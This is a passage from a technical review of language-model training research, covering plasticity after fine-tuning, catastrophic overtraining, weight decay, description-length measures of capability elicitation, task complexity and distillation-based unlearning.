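The same settings may also suit one model better than another. Liu and colleagues trained a single checkpoint at three sampling temperatures. After the second stage, it scored 52.4 on AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6, 56.8 at 0.85 and 56.7 at 1.0. That 4.4-point range is a large part of the difference between their two starting models, so some apparent losses of plasticity might disappear with better settings.

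Low entropy does not always mean a worse result. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) recommends measuring entropy before RL and argues that too much SFT uses up the variety that RL needs. But in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026), three versions of a model with different entropy finished within 1.1 points of one another on geometry problems at pass@16, with no statistically clear difference. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) suggests that changes in the weights also matter. Its over-trained models had moved far from their original weights before RL, and during RL they received larger gradients but changed and improved less.

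Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to remove a gap between two models most easily when the weaker one already has the ability but uses it badly. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and accuracy after RL. Fine-tuning on eight corrupted examples, which taught only the form of an answer, and then applying RL still led to a better final score than RL alone.

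*PRIOR* (2026) shows the same thing with three versions of a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. Before RL, the versions scored 59.3%, 47.4% and 43.5% with tools, but 59.7%, 62.1% and 63.5% without them. The third version's low score with tools came from poor tool use, since it scored highest without them. After RL, the three scored 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2% with tools, though they still used tools differently.

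## Pretraining checkpoints that instruction tuning separates

Models can also develop hidden differences during pretraining, before any tuning. Researchers test for these differences by applying instruction tuning or other fine-tuning to several base models, often checkpoints from a single pretraining run.

### Progress that appears only after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze (2025), in *Amuro & Char*, applied this test to checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early OLMo model. They fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on several tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and also on a general instruction dataset. They then compared scores before and after tuning, with four worked examples in every prompt.

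On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the base model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off, and fine-tuning did not raise its score at any checkpoint. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning raised that score a lot at every checkpoint, and later checkpoints reached higher scores after fine-tuning, so pretraining had evidently kept improving the model in a way that the base model's score did not reflect. The benefit stopped growing at around step 424,000, or roughly 1.8 trillion tokens.

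According to Sun and Dredze, the base model was only guessing on the classification tasks, and a test can't rank checkpoints if they all fail it. Another measure, for example the loss on unseen text, might have separated them without any fine-tuning. But anyone who judged the extra pretraining only by MNLI scores before fine-tuning would have thought it useless for that task.

After fine-tuning, early checkpoints did well only when the test prompt had the same format as the training examples, while later ones did about as well with an ordinary written instruction. Forgetting was similar at every stage of pretraining. Training on a classification task cut scores on text-generation tasks by 61.4% on average, whereas training on a generation task left classification scores unchanged, though scores already at chance level had little room to fall.

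### A better base model that tunes worse

More pretraining can also do harm that shows up only after tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared OLMo-1B checkpoints with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The base model kept improving to the end on every benchmark tested. But after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token one.

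The tuning data came from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with preferred responses. The 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the answers to instructions, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. So it was worse at the new task and had lost more of its earlier ability. Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three tuning runs, so an unlucky run or a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

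Training the same checkpoints to answer questions about images caused only the second kind of harm. Scores on the image tasks did not fall, but scores on some text benchmarks did. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra pretraining.

Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B checkpoints trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the ratio alone set the threshold, OLMo-7B would need some 17 trillion tokens to reach it. Nobody has shown that it does, but training on that many tokens is plausible, since Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion.

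### The noise test

To explain the reversal, Springer and colleagues measured how easily any change to the weights damages a model. They added random noise of a fixed size:

θ̃ = θ + ε, where ε is drawn from N(0, γ²Σ)

Here θ is the model's weights and γ sets the size of the noise. Σ adjusts the noise to the scale each layer's weights had before pretraining, so every checkpoint gets the same amount. The paper then measured how much the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose. Because the model can't learn anything from noise, the rise measures only how fragile the weights are.

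For this test, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. With γ held fixed, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. They call this progressive sensitivity.

A noisy model's perplexity is the base model's perplexity plus the increase caused by the noise. As pretraining continues, the base perplexity falls but the increase grows. Suppose three increasingly long runs give base perplexities of 30, 27 and 26, and the noise adds 1, 2 and 5. The noisy models then have perplexities of 31, 29 and 31, a U-shaped curve. Past the bottom of the U, more pretraining makes the noisy model worse, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. With larger noise, the turning point comes earlier in pretraining.

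Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each model removed the problem only in some cases. After tuning on maths or code, for example, perplexity on web text still eventually rose with longer pretraining. A lower rate could delay the damage, but the model then learned less of the new task.

A simple mathematical model gives the same curve. Take a network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices in turn. During training, it learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But each matrix also amplifies the noise in the other, and the new feature adds 2dγ²σ to the error from that source. The net change is roughly

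(2dγ² − σ) · σ

Learning another feature helps even a noisy network as long as σ is larger than 2dγ². The network learns the weak features last, and once σ drops below that value, each new feature does more harm than good. On this account, a model becomes fragile simply because it has learned more fine detail, which is easy to disturb.

### Tokens or learning rate?

The public OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from one pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, as is usual. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had therefore seen more text than the earlier checkpoints and also trained at a lower rate, and Springer and colleagues point out that the comparison can't separate these two effects. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate causes much of the damage.

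Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For a single weight in a valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηh), so the weight settles only if h is less than 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of narrow valleys, and lowering the rate lets the model settle in them, where a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Language models use more complicated optimizers, so this threshold is only a guide for them.

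Calculating the sharpness of a large model directly would take too much computation, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it with a version of the noise test. They added tiny random changes to the weights and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The estimate closely tracked the true sharpness in a model small enough for them to calculate both.

The most informative models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of pretraining tokens were the only cause, forgetting should have grown steadily during the constant phase too.

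A developer might therefore avoid some of the damage from overtraining by changing the learning rate schedule, without training on less data. However, the number of tokens may still matter. In Springer and colleagues' small models the learning rate always fell to zero, so a difference in the final rate can't explain why the longer runs were more fragile. Those runs did spend more steps at low rates, which might have made the models sharper, but neither paper separates this effect from the effect of training on more tokens.

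Rofin and colleagues also explain why a lower learning rate during fine-tuning protects a model. Larger steps have diminishing returns in reducing the fine-tuning loss, but the drift in the model's internal representations keeps growing in proportion to step size. Many small steps can therefore reach the same loss with less drift. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had much the same effect as raising the fine-tuning learning rate. On this view, an overtrained model changes too readily. However, Rofin and colleagues compared models by their loss on the fine-tuning data, so their results don't explain why OLMo-1B also got worse at following new instructions.

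The evidence that a falling learning rate causes the sharpness is mostly correlational, as they acknowledge. They tried to test it directly by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness hardly differed between the two runs and even seemed to decline slightly, so the experiment didn't show the predicted effect. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training data interfered, and either could be right. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is a better sign for their account. They cite it as finding that controlling sharpness during pretraining reduces later forgetting.

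Sharpness is probably not the full explanation either. Springer and colleagues used the curvature at the starting weights to predict the damage from noise and from fine-tuning. The prediction was accurate for very small changes, but larger changes did considerably more harm than predicted.

### Weight decay and plasticity

Checkpoints from one run differ in several ways at once. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, instead pretrained separate models and varied a single setting. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

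θₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − ηₜ · λ · θ′ₜ

Here θ′ₜ is the weights after the usual update, ηₜ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. (Han and colleagues' formula calculates the decay from the weights before the update, which makes almost no difference.) Developers commonly set λ to 0.1, which removes 0.004% of each weight per step at a learning rate of 0.0004. At the same learning rate, λ = 1 removes 0.04%.

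Han and colleagues trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models on either 20 or 140 tokens per weight. The lower figure is a standard estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of worked reasoning problems, covering subjects such as maths and medicine, and averaged the results. These are the best values of λ among those they tried:

| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
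|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five rows, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the one that did best after fine-tuning. The tie in the 4B row means little, because Han and colleagues tried only three values for that model (0, 0.1 and 1.0). For OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per weight, 1.0 was the highest value they tried, so the optimum could be higher.

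Ordinary benchmarks would not have helped the developer much. Before fine-tuning, the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per weight averaged 0.49 on five common benchmarks with a weight decay (λ) of 0.1 and 0.50 with λ = 1.0. At 140 tokens per weight, the models with λ of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 had pretraining losses of 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706. The model with λ = 1.0 had a perplexity about 10% higher than the model with λ = 0.1 and scored lower on the benchmarks (0.56 compared with 0.61). But after fine-tuning, the models with λ of 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the model with the default of 0.1.

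The comparison at 140 tokens per weight is less reliable than the others because Han and colleagues took the λ = 0.1 model from an earlier project and trained the rest themselves, so the models may differ in more than weight decay. At 20 tokens per weight, they repeated the OLMo-2 experiment with three pretraining learning rates, and separately with 27 combinations of fine-tuning settings. Stronger weight decay consistently led to better results, so a poorly chosen fine-tuning learning rate is unlikely to explain the advantage.

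Han and colleagues propose three reasons why weight decay might help:

- It makes information inside the model easier to read. A simple linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the models with stronger weight decay.
- It simplifies the matrices that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to. At λ = 1.0, about half as many directions accounted for nearly all of one such matrix's strength.
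- It reduces overfitting, measured as the gap between the loss on the pretraining data and the loss on unseen text.

All three changes accompany the better results, but Han and colleagues did not vary them separately, so they can't say which one matters. Models with greater plasticity learned more from fine-tuning but sometimes forgot more of what they knew before it.

### When the model first sees the data

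Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* that durability can depend on when a model is first trained on the relevant data. Their models differed in whether pretraining had included some of the post-training data, unlike Sheikh's reasoning models, which differed in how often their training texts had been repeated.

Feng and colleagues pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied how much of a set of music texts they mixed in, from none to all of it. They then trained every model on the music texts alone until it stopped improving. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on chemistry texts and checked how well each could still predict music texts.

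Just after post-training, the loss on music was nearly the same whatever fraction of the pretraining data was music, so it barely predicted how much each model would later forget. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, which could explain the result by itself. To rule that out, Feng and colleagues let every model see each music text exactly once, either in pretraining or in the second stage. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the loss on music worse before the chemistry training and better after it. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the extremes. But the loss after chemistry training kept improving as the early share grew, so the best division seems to depend on how much a developer cares about performance before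 further training.

The explanation uses the same kind of two-matrix network as Springer and colleagues' theory, in which a feature with a strength of exactly zero gets no gradient and stays at zero. If pretraining includes no music, the network never forms features specific to music, so post-training has to change features that other subjects share. Chemistry training then reverses those changes. If pretraining includes a little music, the network forms separate features for it, which chemistry training doesn't affect. Real language models can probably form new features during post-training, so the theory is best read as exaggerating a tendency.

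The benefit also appeared when the second stage was instruction tuning, but less reliably. In the 135-million-parameter models, early exposure to FLAN, an older instruction dataset, made the tuning more durable. In the billion-parameter models, it did not noticeably increase how much instruction tuning survived at a given level of performance on the new task, though the models kept more of their general ability. With Tülu 3, a newer instruction dataset, the billion-parameter models did show the benefit.

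The instruction data used to pretrain base models such as OLMo 3 may therefore make their later instruction tuning last longer. But Feng and colleagues mixed their data into the main pretraining stage, and instruction data concentrated late in pretraining may work differently.

They also looked for the pattern in OLMo-2 7B, whose pretraining they could not change. They trained its SFT checkpoint on chemistry texts and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its own instruction-tuning examples. Its predictions worsened least on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Even among examples that the SFT checkpoint predicted equally well before the chemistry training, its predictions worsened about four times less on those that the base model had predicted well. This fits the idea that early learning lasts longer, but the base model may also have a low loss on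 text that is easy to predict, even if it had never seen anything like it.

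## Counting the information needed to bring out a capability

All of Sun and Dredze's OLMo-1B checkpoints scored around chance on MNLI before fine-tuning, but the later ones did better after it. A model can score at chance because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability but doesn't show it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart by counting the bits of information a model takes from its training data in reaching a good score.

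Elicitation here means that fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching means that fine-tuning has to supply it. The distinction matters partly for safety. If a few examples can elicit a dangerous capability, people with little data or computing power can use it, while a capability that needs teaching is harder for them to acquire.

### Predict, pay, update

If a model gives an outcome a probability of p, a code built on the model's predictions can transmit that outcome in −log₂ p bits. This length equals the model's cross-entropy loss on that outcome, measured in bits.

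Suppose Alice has 1,000 questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice sends Bob the answers like this:

1. Both copies of the model predict the first answer.
2. Alice sends the true answer in a code based on that prediction. If the model gave it a probability of 1/4, the message costs 2 bits.
3. Bob decodes the answer, and both of them train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical.
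4. They move on to the next question with the updated model.

This method is called prequential coding, from "predictive sequential". At the end, Bob has every answer and the same trained model as Alice, though she never sent any weights. The total length of Alice's message is the sum of the losses on each example, measured just before the model first trains on it. An ordinary training log already contains those losses, so nobody has to encode anything.

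Some of that cost would remain even with the finished model, because its predictions are not perfect. Donoway and colleagues subtract this remainder to get the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ₌₁…ₙ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on unseen test questions. EDL estimates how much information the model has learned that also helps it answer new questions.

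Suppose two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 2 bits per label, equivalent to random guessing among four options, and end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. Model A's loss stays at 2 bits for the first 10 examples and then drops immediately to 0.2. Model B's loss falls linearly, so it averages 1.1 bits.

| Model | Cost of the first pass | Cost with the finished model | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
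| A | 10 × 2 + 990 × 0.2 = 218 bits | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits | 18 bits |
| B | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 bits | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits | 900 bits |

The two models have the same loss as each other before training and again after it, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 50. Training seems to have elicited a capability that Model A already had and taught Model B a new one.

A low EDL points to elicitation only if the model also improved. With a model that learned nothing, each label would take 2 bits to encode both during training and at the end, so the EDL would be zero. Random labels should also give an EDL near zero, however much the model is trained, because memorising random answers doesn't help with new questions. An experimenter can therefore use random labels as a control.

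### What can distort the count

EDL adds up how much higher the model's loss was at each point in the first pass than at the end of training. On average, the sum can't be negative as long as no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. A learning rate that is too high can break this condition, as can training so long that the model memorises its examples. If Model A kept training until its test loss rose to 0.5 bits, its EDL would be 218 − 500 = −282 bits. A clearly negative EDL therefore suggests that training went wrong, though a slightly negative one may only be noise.

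The formula multiplies the final test loss by n, so small changes in that loss can change the EDL a lot. Suppose that a few more passes through the same examples lower the test loss of both invented models to 0.1 bits. The total number of bits from the first pass is already fixed, so each EDL rises by 100 bits, to 118 and 1,000. The ratio between them falls from 50 to about 8, even though neither model's learning during the first pass has changed.

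EDL also depends on the training method. If a lower learning rate made Model A take 100 examples to improve instead of 10, its EDL would be 180 bits, even though its starting weights were the same. Donoway and colleagues see this as a real difference in how efficiently the two methods extract information, and they advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models. Even then, a single learning rate can favour one model over the other, as may have happened in Ruan and colleagues' experiments.

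Learning the answer format can also distort the measurement. Suppose every training answer begins with "The answer is". Those words add to a base model's loss until it learns the phrase, while an instruction-tuned model may give similar wording a high probability from the start. The base model would then have the higher EDL even if both models were equally able to answer the questions. Because the format is quick to learn, the loss can also fall early in training for reasons unrelated to the capability. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer itself, or teaching the format separately beforehand, for instance with worked examples in the prompt.

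Another difficulty is that EDL has no fixed target. If a Model C's loss fell in a straight line from 2 bits to only 1.5, its EDL would be 1,750 − 1,500 = 250 bits. That is well below Model B's EDL, but only because Model C learned so little.

An earlier measure avoids this. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, proposed surplus description length (SDL), in which the experimenter first chooses a loss ε that counts as success:

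SDL = Σᵢ₌₁…∞ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Here L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples. With ε set at 0.2 bits, Model C has accumulated 1,550 bits after 1,000 examples and still hasn't reached the target, so the experimenter can report only that its SDL exceeds 1,550 bits. Donoway and colleagues replaced the target with the loss the model reached because SDL assumes an almost unlimited supply of data, which fine-tuning rarely has. This makes EDL easier to compute but harder to compare between models that finish at different losses.

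Whitney and colleagues also showed that comparing representations at a single dataset size can mislead. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from different representations of the images. With 60 examples, features from an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild the digits) gave a loss of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for features from a network pretrained on small photographs. With about 32,000 examples, the autoencoder features gave the higher loss, 0.13 compared with 0.05. Comparing two language models by training them further could mislead in the same way if the experimenter tries only one amount of training data.

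### One example or a thousand

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. Once Model A has improved, its EDL stays at 18 bits as more data is added, so its EDL per example falls from 0.18 bits with 100 examples to 0.018 bits with 1,000.

To show what teaching might look like, they imagine a task made up of K separate concepts. The model learns each concept the first time it sees it, which lowers the loss on that concept by Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is then

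EDL/n = (KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and Δ = 1, this is about 0.05 bits with 10 examples, 0.30 with 179 (the peak) and 0.10 with 1,000. With few examples, the finished model still fails on most test questions, so few of the bits used to encode the training labels have turned into better predictions. The value rises as the model learns more concepts, and falls once new examples mostly repeat concepts it has already learned.

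A rise followed by a fall therefore suggests teaching, and a steady fall suggests elicitation. But the difference is one of scale. Model A would also show a rise if someone tested it with fewer than 10 examples, because its EDL is zero until it improves.

One label can sometimes be enough to bring out a capability that a model already has among a few candidates. Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways of handling a certain kind of prompt, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a particular question. If the correct label is "yes", it carries −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits and identifies which one to use from then on. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit on average, but an unexpected one can carry more.

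A model's average gain also depends on how often it can use what it learned. If it learns a rule that saves 1 bit on each question where the rule applies, but the rule applies to only 5% of questions, the average loss falls by 0.05 bits. EDL on a broad test can therefore be low even when the model gains a lot on a rare kind of question, which might be the kind a safety evaluator cares about.

### Elicitation and teaching in real models

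*Bits That Count* (2026) reports EDL experiments on several model families and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

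This approach risks being circular, since someone has to decide which abilities a model already had. Donoway and colleagues describe an experiment that addresses this by first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measuring how much information it needed for the target task. The preparation cut the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is the most convincing evidence that EDL tracks the difference between teaching and elicitation, because the experimenters had taught the skill themselves and so knew the model had it. Shuffling the labels brought EDL down to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

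Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trained weights, to see when a LoRA adapter becomes too small to keep up with full fine-tuning. Adapters started to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. They have no theory to explain these values. If adapters can absorb more than 1 bit per weight in teaching, a simple storage limit probably doesn't explain the much lower figure for elicitation.

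Another way to test for elicitation is to withhold the correct answers. The Alignment Forum post *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* describes a method that uses a base model's own answers as the worked examples for its next round and requires those answers to be logically consistent. Repeated fine-tuning with this method recovered 91–99% of the gain from training on correct labels. The model had no outside source for the right answers, so most of that gain must have come from information already in the model.

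Those results came from about 2,000 training examples. They no longer held with about 30,000, because training on correct labels benefited more from the extra data. The model may mostly learn which task to do from the first few thousand labels, and learn something new from later ones. But training a model on its own mistakes might also be enough to make it stop improving.

### Training a hundred random weights

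*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the number of trained weights instead of the amount of data. The researchers trained only a randomly chosen subset of the model's weights and measured how much of the score gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. If the pretrained model scores 20% and the fully fine-tuned one scores 80%, a score of 50% closes half of the gap.

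Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increased. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

At 16 bits each, 100 weights take up 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, and a short random seed can specify which weights they are. Even a rank-8 adapter on a single large matrix has hundreds of times as many weights. Since randomly chosen weights work, the useful change can't depend on finding a few special ones. Many different small adjustments seem able to push the model towards behaviour it is already capable of.

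The number of trained weights limits how much information the finished change can store, but not how much data an experimenter uses to find it. For example, an experimenter could train 100 weights on 100,000 examples. This result and a low EDL are therefore separate evidence for elicitation, and a model could in principle show one without the other.

### The shortest program that does the task

A prompt, a set of training examples and an adapter are different ways to get a model to do a task, and it isn't obvious how to compare their sizes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, treats all of them as computer programs and counts their bits. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score:

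C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score, and P_θ is a program P that can use the model's weights θ, which don't count toward the program's length. If the task is GSM8K and the target is 90%, C is the smallest number of bits someone has to add to the model for it to solve 90% of the problems.

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general, for the same reasons that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which task complexity extends. But the length of any working program is an upper bound, because the shortest one can't be longer. Failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists, since a better search might find one.

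Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for three kinds of program:

- Data programs contain compressed training examples. When the program runs, it unpacks the examples, trains the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model's own predictions do the compressing, so this is much like prequential coding, except that the program has to include the questions as well as the answers.
- Parametric programs contain the weights of a finished adapter.
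- Inference-control programs leave the weights alone and contain a compressed prompt, made up of worked examples with or without an explanation of the task.

Each program is a Python script plus any data it loads, and its length excludes standard software libraries. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

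Short programs were enough to raise the pretrained models' scores substantially. Before any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Much of that length is overhead, since the bare scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits depending on the method. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

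By the same standard, some existing estimates of how much information fine-tuning adds are far too high. Earlier work compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest training dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, so the data that produced such a change can be a hundred times smaller than the compressed change.

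### Programs for pretrained and post-trained models

The comparison that bears most directly on instruction tuning uses the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for programs for each checkpoint separately, on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. These are the best scores they found for the pretrained checkpoints, with the program length at which the score levelled off:

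| Pretrained checkpoint | Task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 MB) |
| Olmo3-7B | IFEval | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 MB) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 GB) |

The post-trained checkpoints could match such scores with far shorter programs, and programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved their results. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes high performance accessible with a program of less than a kilobyte. A program that short holds little more than the script and a brief prompt.

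Two models can be capable of the same score but differ by a factor of hundreds or more in how much information someone must add to reach it. A benchmark run with a fixed prompt would show part of this difference as a gap in scores, but a test that allowed unlimited fine-tuning could show none of it.

The most striking figure, 6.2 gigabytes, is probably a very loose upper bound. It is about the size of all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, so the program evidently contains a complete fine-tuned copy of the model and doesn't need the pretrained one. In principle, a program could instead contain the compressed training data and repeat the training run. With a dataset of about 3 × 10⁷ bits, that program would be more than a thousand times smaller. The Olmo3 figures are also upper bounds, but they are a safer guide to what post-training saved.

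Part of the drop also has a simpler explanation. The developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, so the post-trained checkpoints already contained information about these tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and added two other tasks, translation and e-SNLI (inference problems with written explanations), to separate the effects.

Post-training shortened the programs and also raised SmolLM3's best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. These gains don't prove that the higher scores were out of the pretrained model's reach, because this definition allows a program to contain the post-trained weights. Such a program would take up 6 gigabytes, though, which is too large to count as a superficial change.

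### What remains of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this measure to restate the 2023 hypothesis that models learn nearly everything in pretraining. In their version, reaching a high score on many useful tasks would take a long program without a pretrained model, but only a short one with it. They don't define "short" or "high" because they see no principled threshold for either.

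This makes the hypothesis clearer but also a matter of degree. It holds for Olmo3-32B on GSM8K if half a kilobyte counts as short and 72% counts as high, but the experiments don't support it if high means 90%, since even the longest programs did not do much better than 78.4%. The part of the definition about working without a pretrained model is also hard to test, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that solves word problems from scratch. The best evidence is indirect. Starting from random weights, the same methods got Olmo3-7B to only 1.1% on GSM8K.

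One objection to the original hypothesis is that performance doesn't level off after a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues recount that Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert found that models often keep improving with much more fine-tuning or post-training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. The new definition can accommodate this, because a higher target score may need a longer program. But that doesn't refute the critics, who can still argue that the last 10 or 20 points often make a model useful and that gaining them takes real learning.

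*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* raises a different objection. It counts knowledge as superficial only if changing the model's output layer is enough to bring it out, and finds that maths problems need more than that. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this kind of training on Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to the output layer, which is reasonable, since a short prompt can change how every layer processes a question. But the disagreement is partly about whether "superficial" should refer to how short a change is to write down or how deep into the network it reaches.

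Lambert goes further in his newsletter, Interconnects, and calls the hypothesis wrong. He argues that post-training has long done more than change style, and points to the long chains of thought that models now write before they answer. The experiments on task complexity don't settle this. A pretrained model may be able to reason at length after a few hundred bytes of prompting, but GSM8K problems are too short to show whether that much prompting is enough for harder work.

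Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it, so program length doesn't measure how hard the program was to find. The combination of a six-digit safe takes about 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may need up to a million attempts. A critic could accept every reported length and still argue that post-training does the difficult part by searching for the program.

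## Relearning speed in models with matched outputs

A capability that takes few bits to bring out should also return quickly in training, as reasoning did in Sheikh's drilled models. Relearning speed is the number of training steps or examples a model needs to reach a given level on a task, and can show what its weights kept from earlier training. It is most informative when the models being compared produce the same outputs before relearning begins. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) nearly achieved this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

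### An oracle and two students

Unlearning aims to remove a capability from a trained model. Ideally the result would behave like an "oracle", a model that never saw the relevant data. Lee and colleagues trained such oracles from scratch, along with "reference" models of the same design that did see the data. They did this in two settings:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld from the oracle | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
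| Seen by both models | English web text | Addition, subtraction and English text |
| Weights | 100 million | 300 million |
| Oracle's pretraining | 1 billion tokens | About 100 million tokens |
| Reference model's pretraining | 2 billion tokens | About 100 million tokens |
| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

They then trained the reference model to copy the oracle's probabilities for the next token. The training minimised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

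KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the oracle's probability for token x and Q(x) is the student's. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A second student, with the same design but random starting weights, went through the same training. The texts included the withheld kind, so on Korean text both students learned to make the oracle's poor predictions. Their divergence from the oracle fell close to zero.

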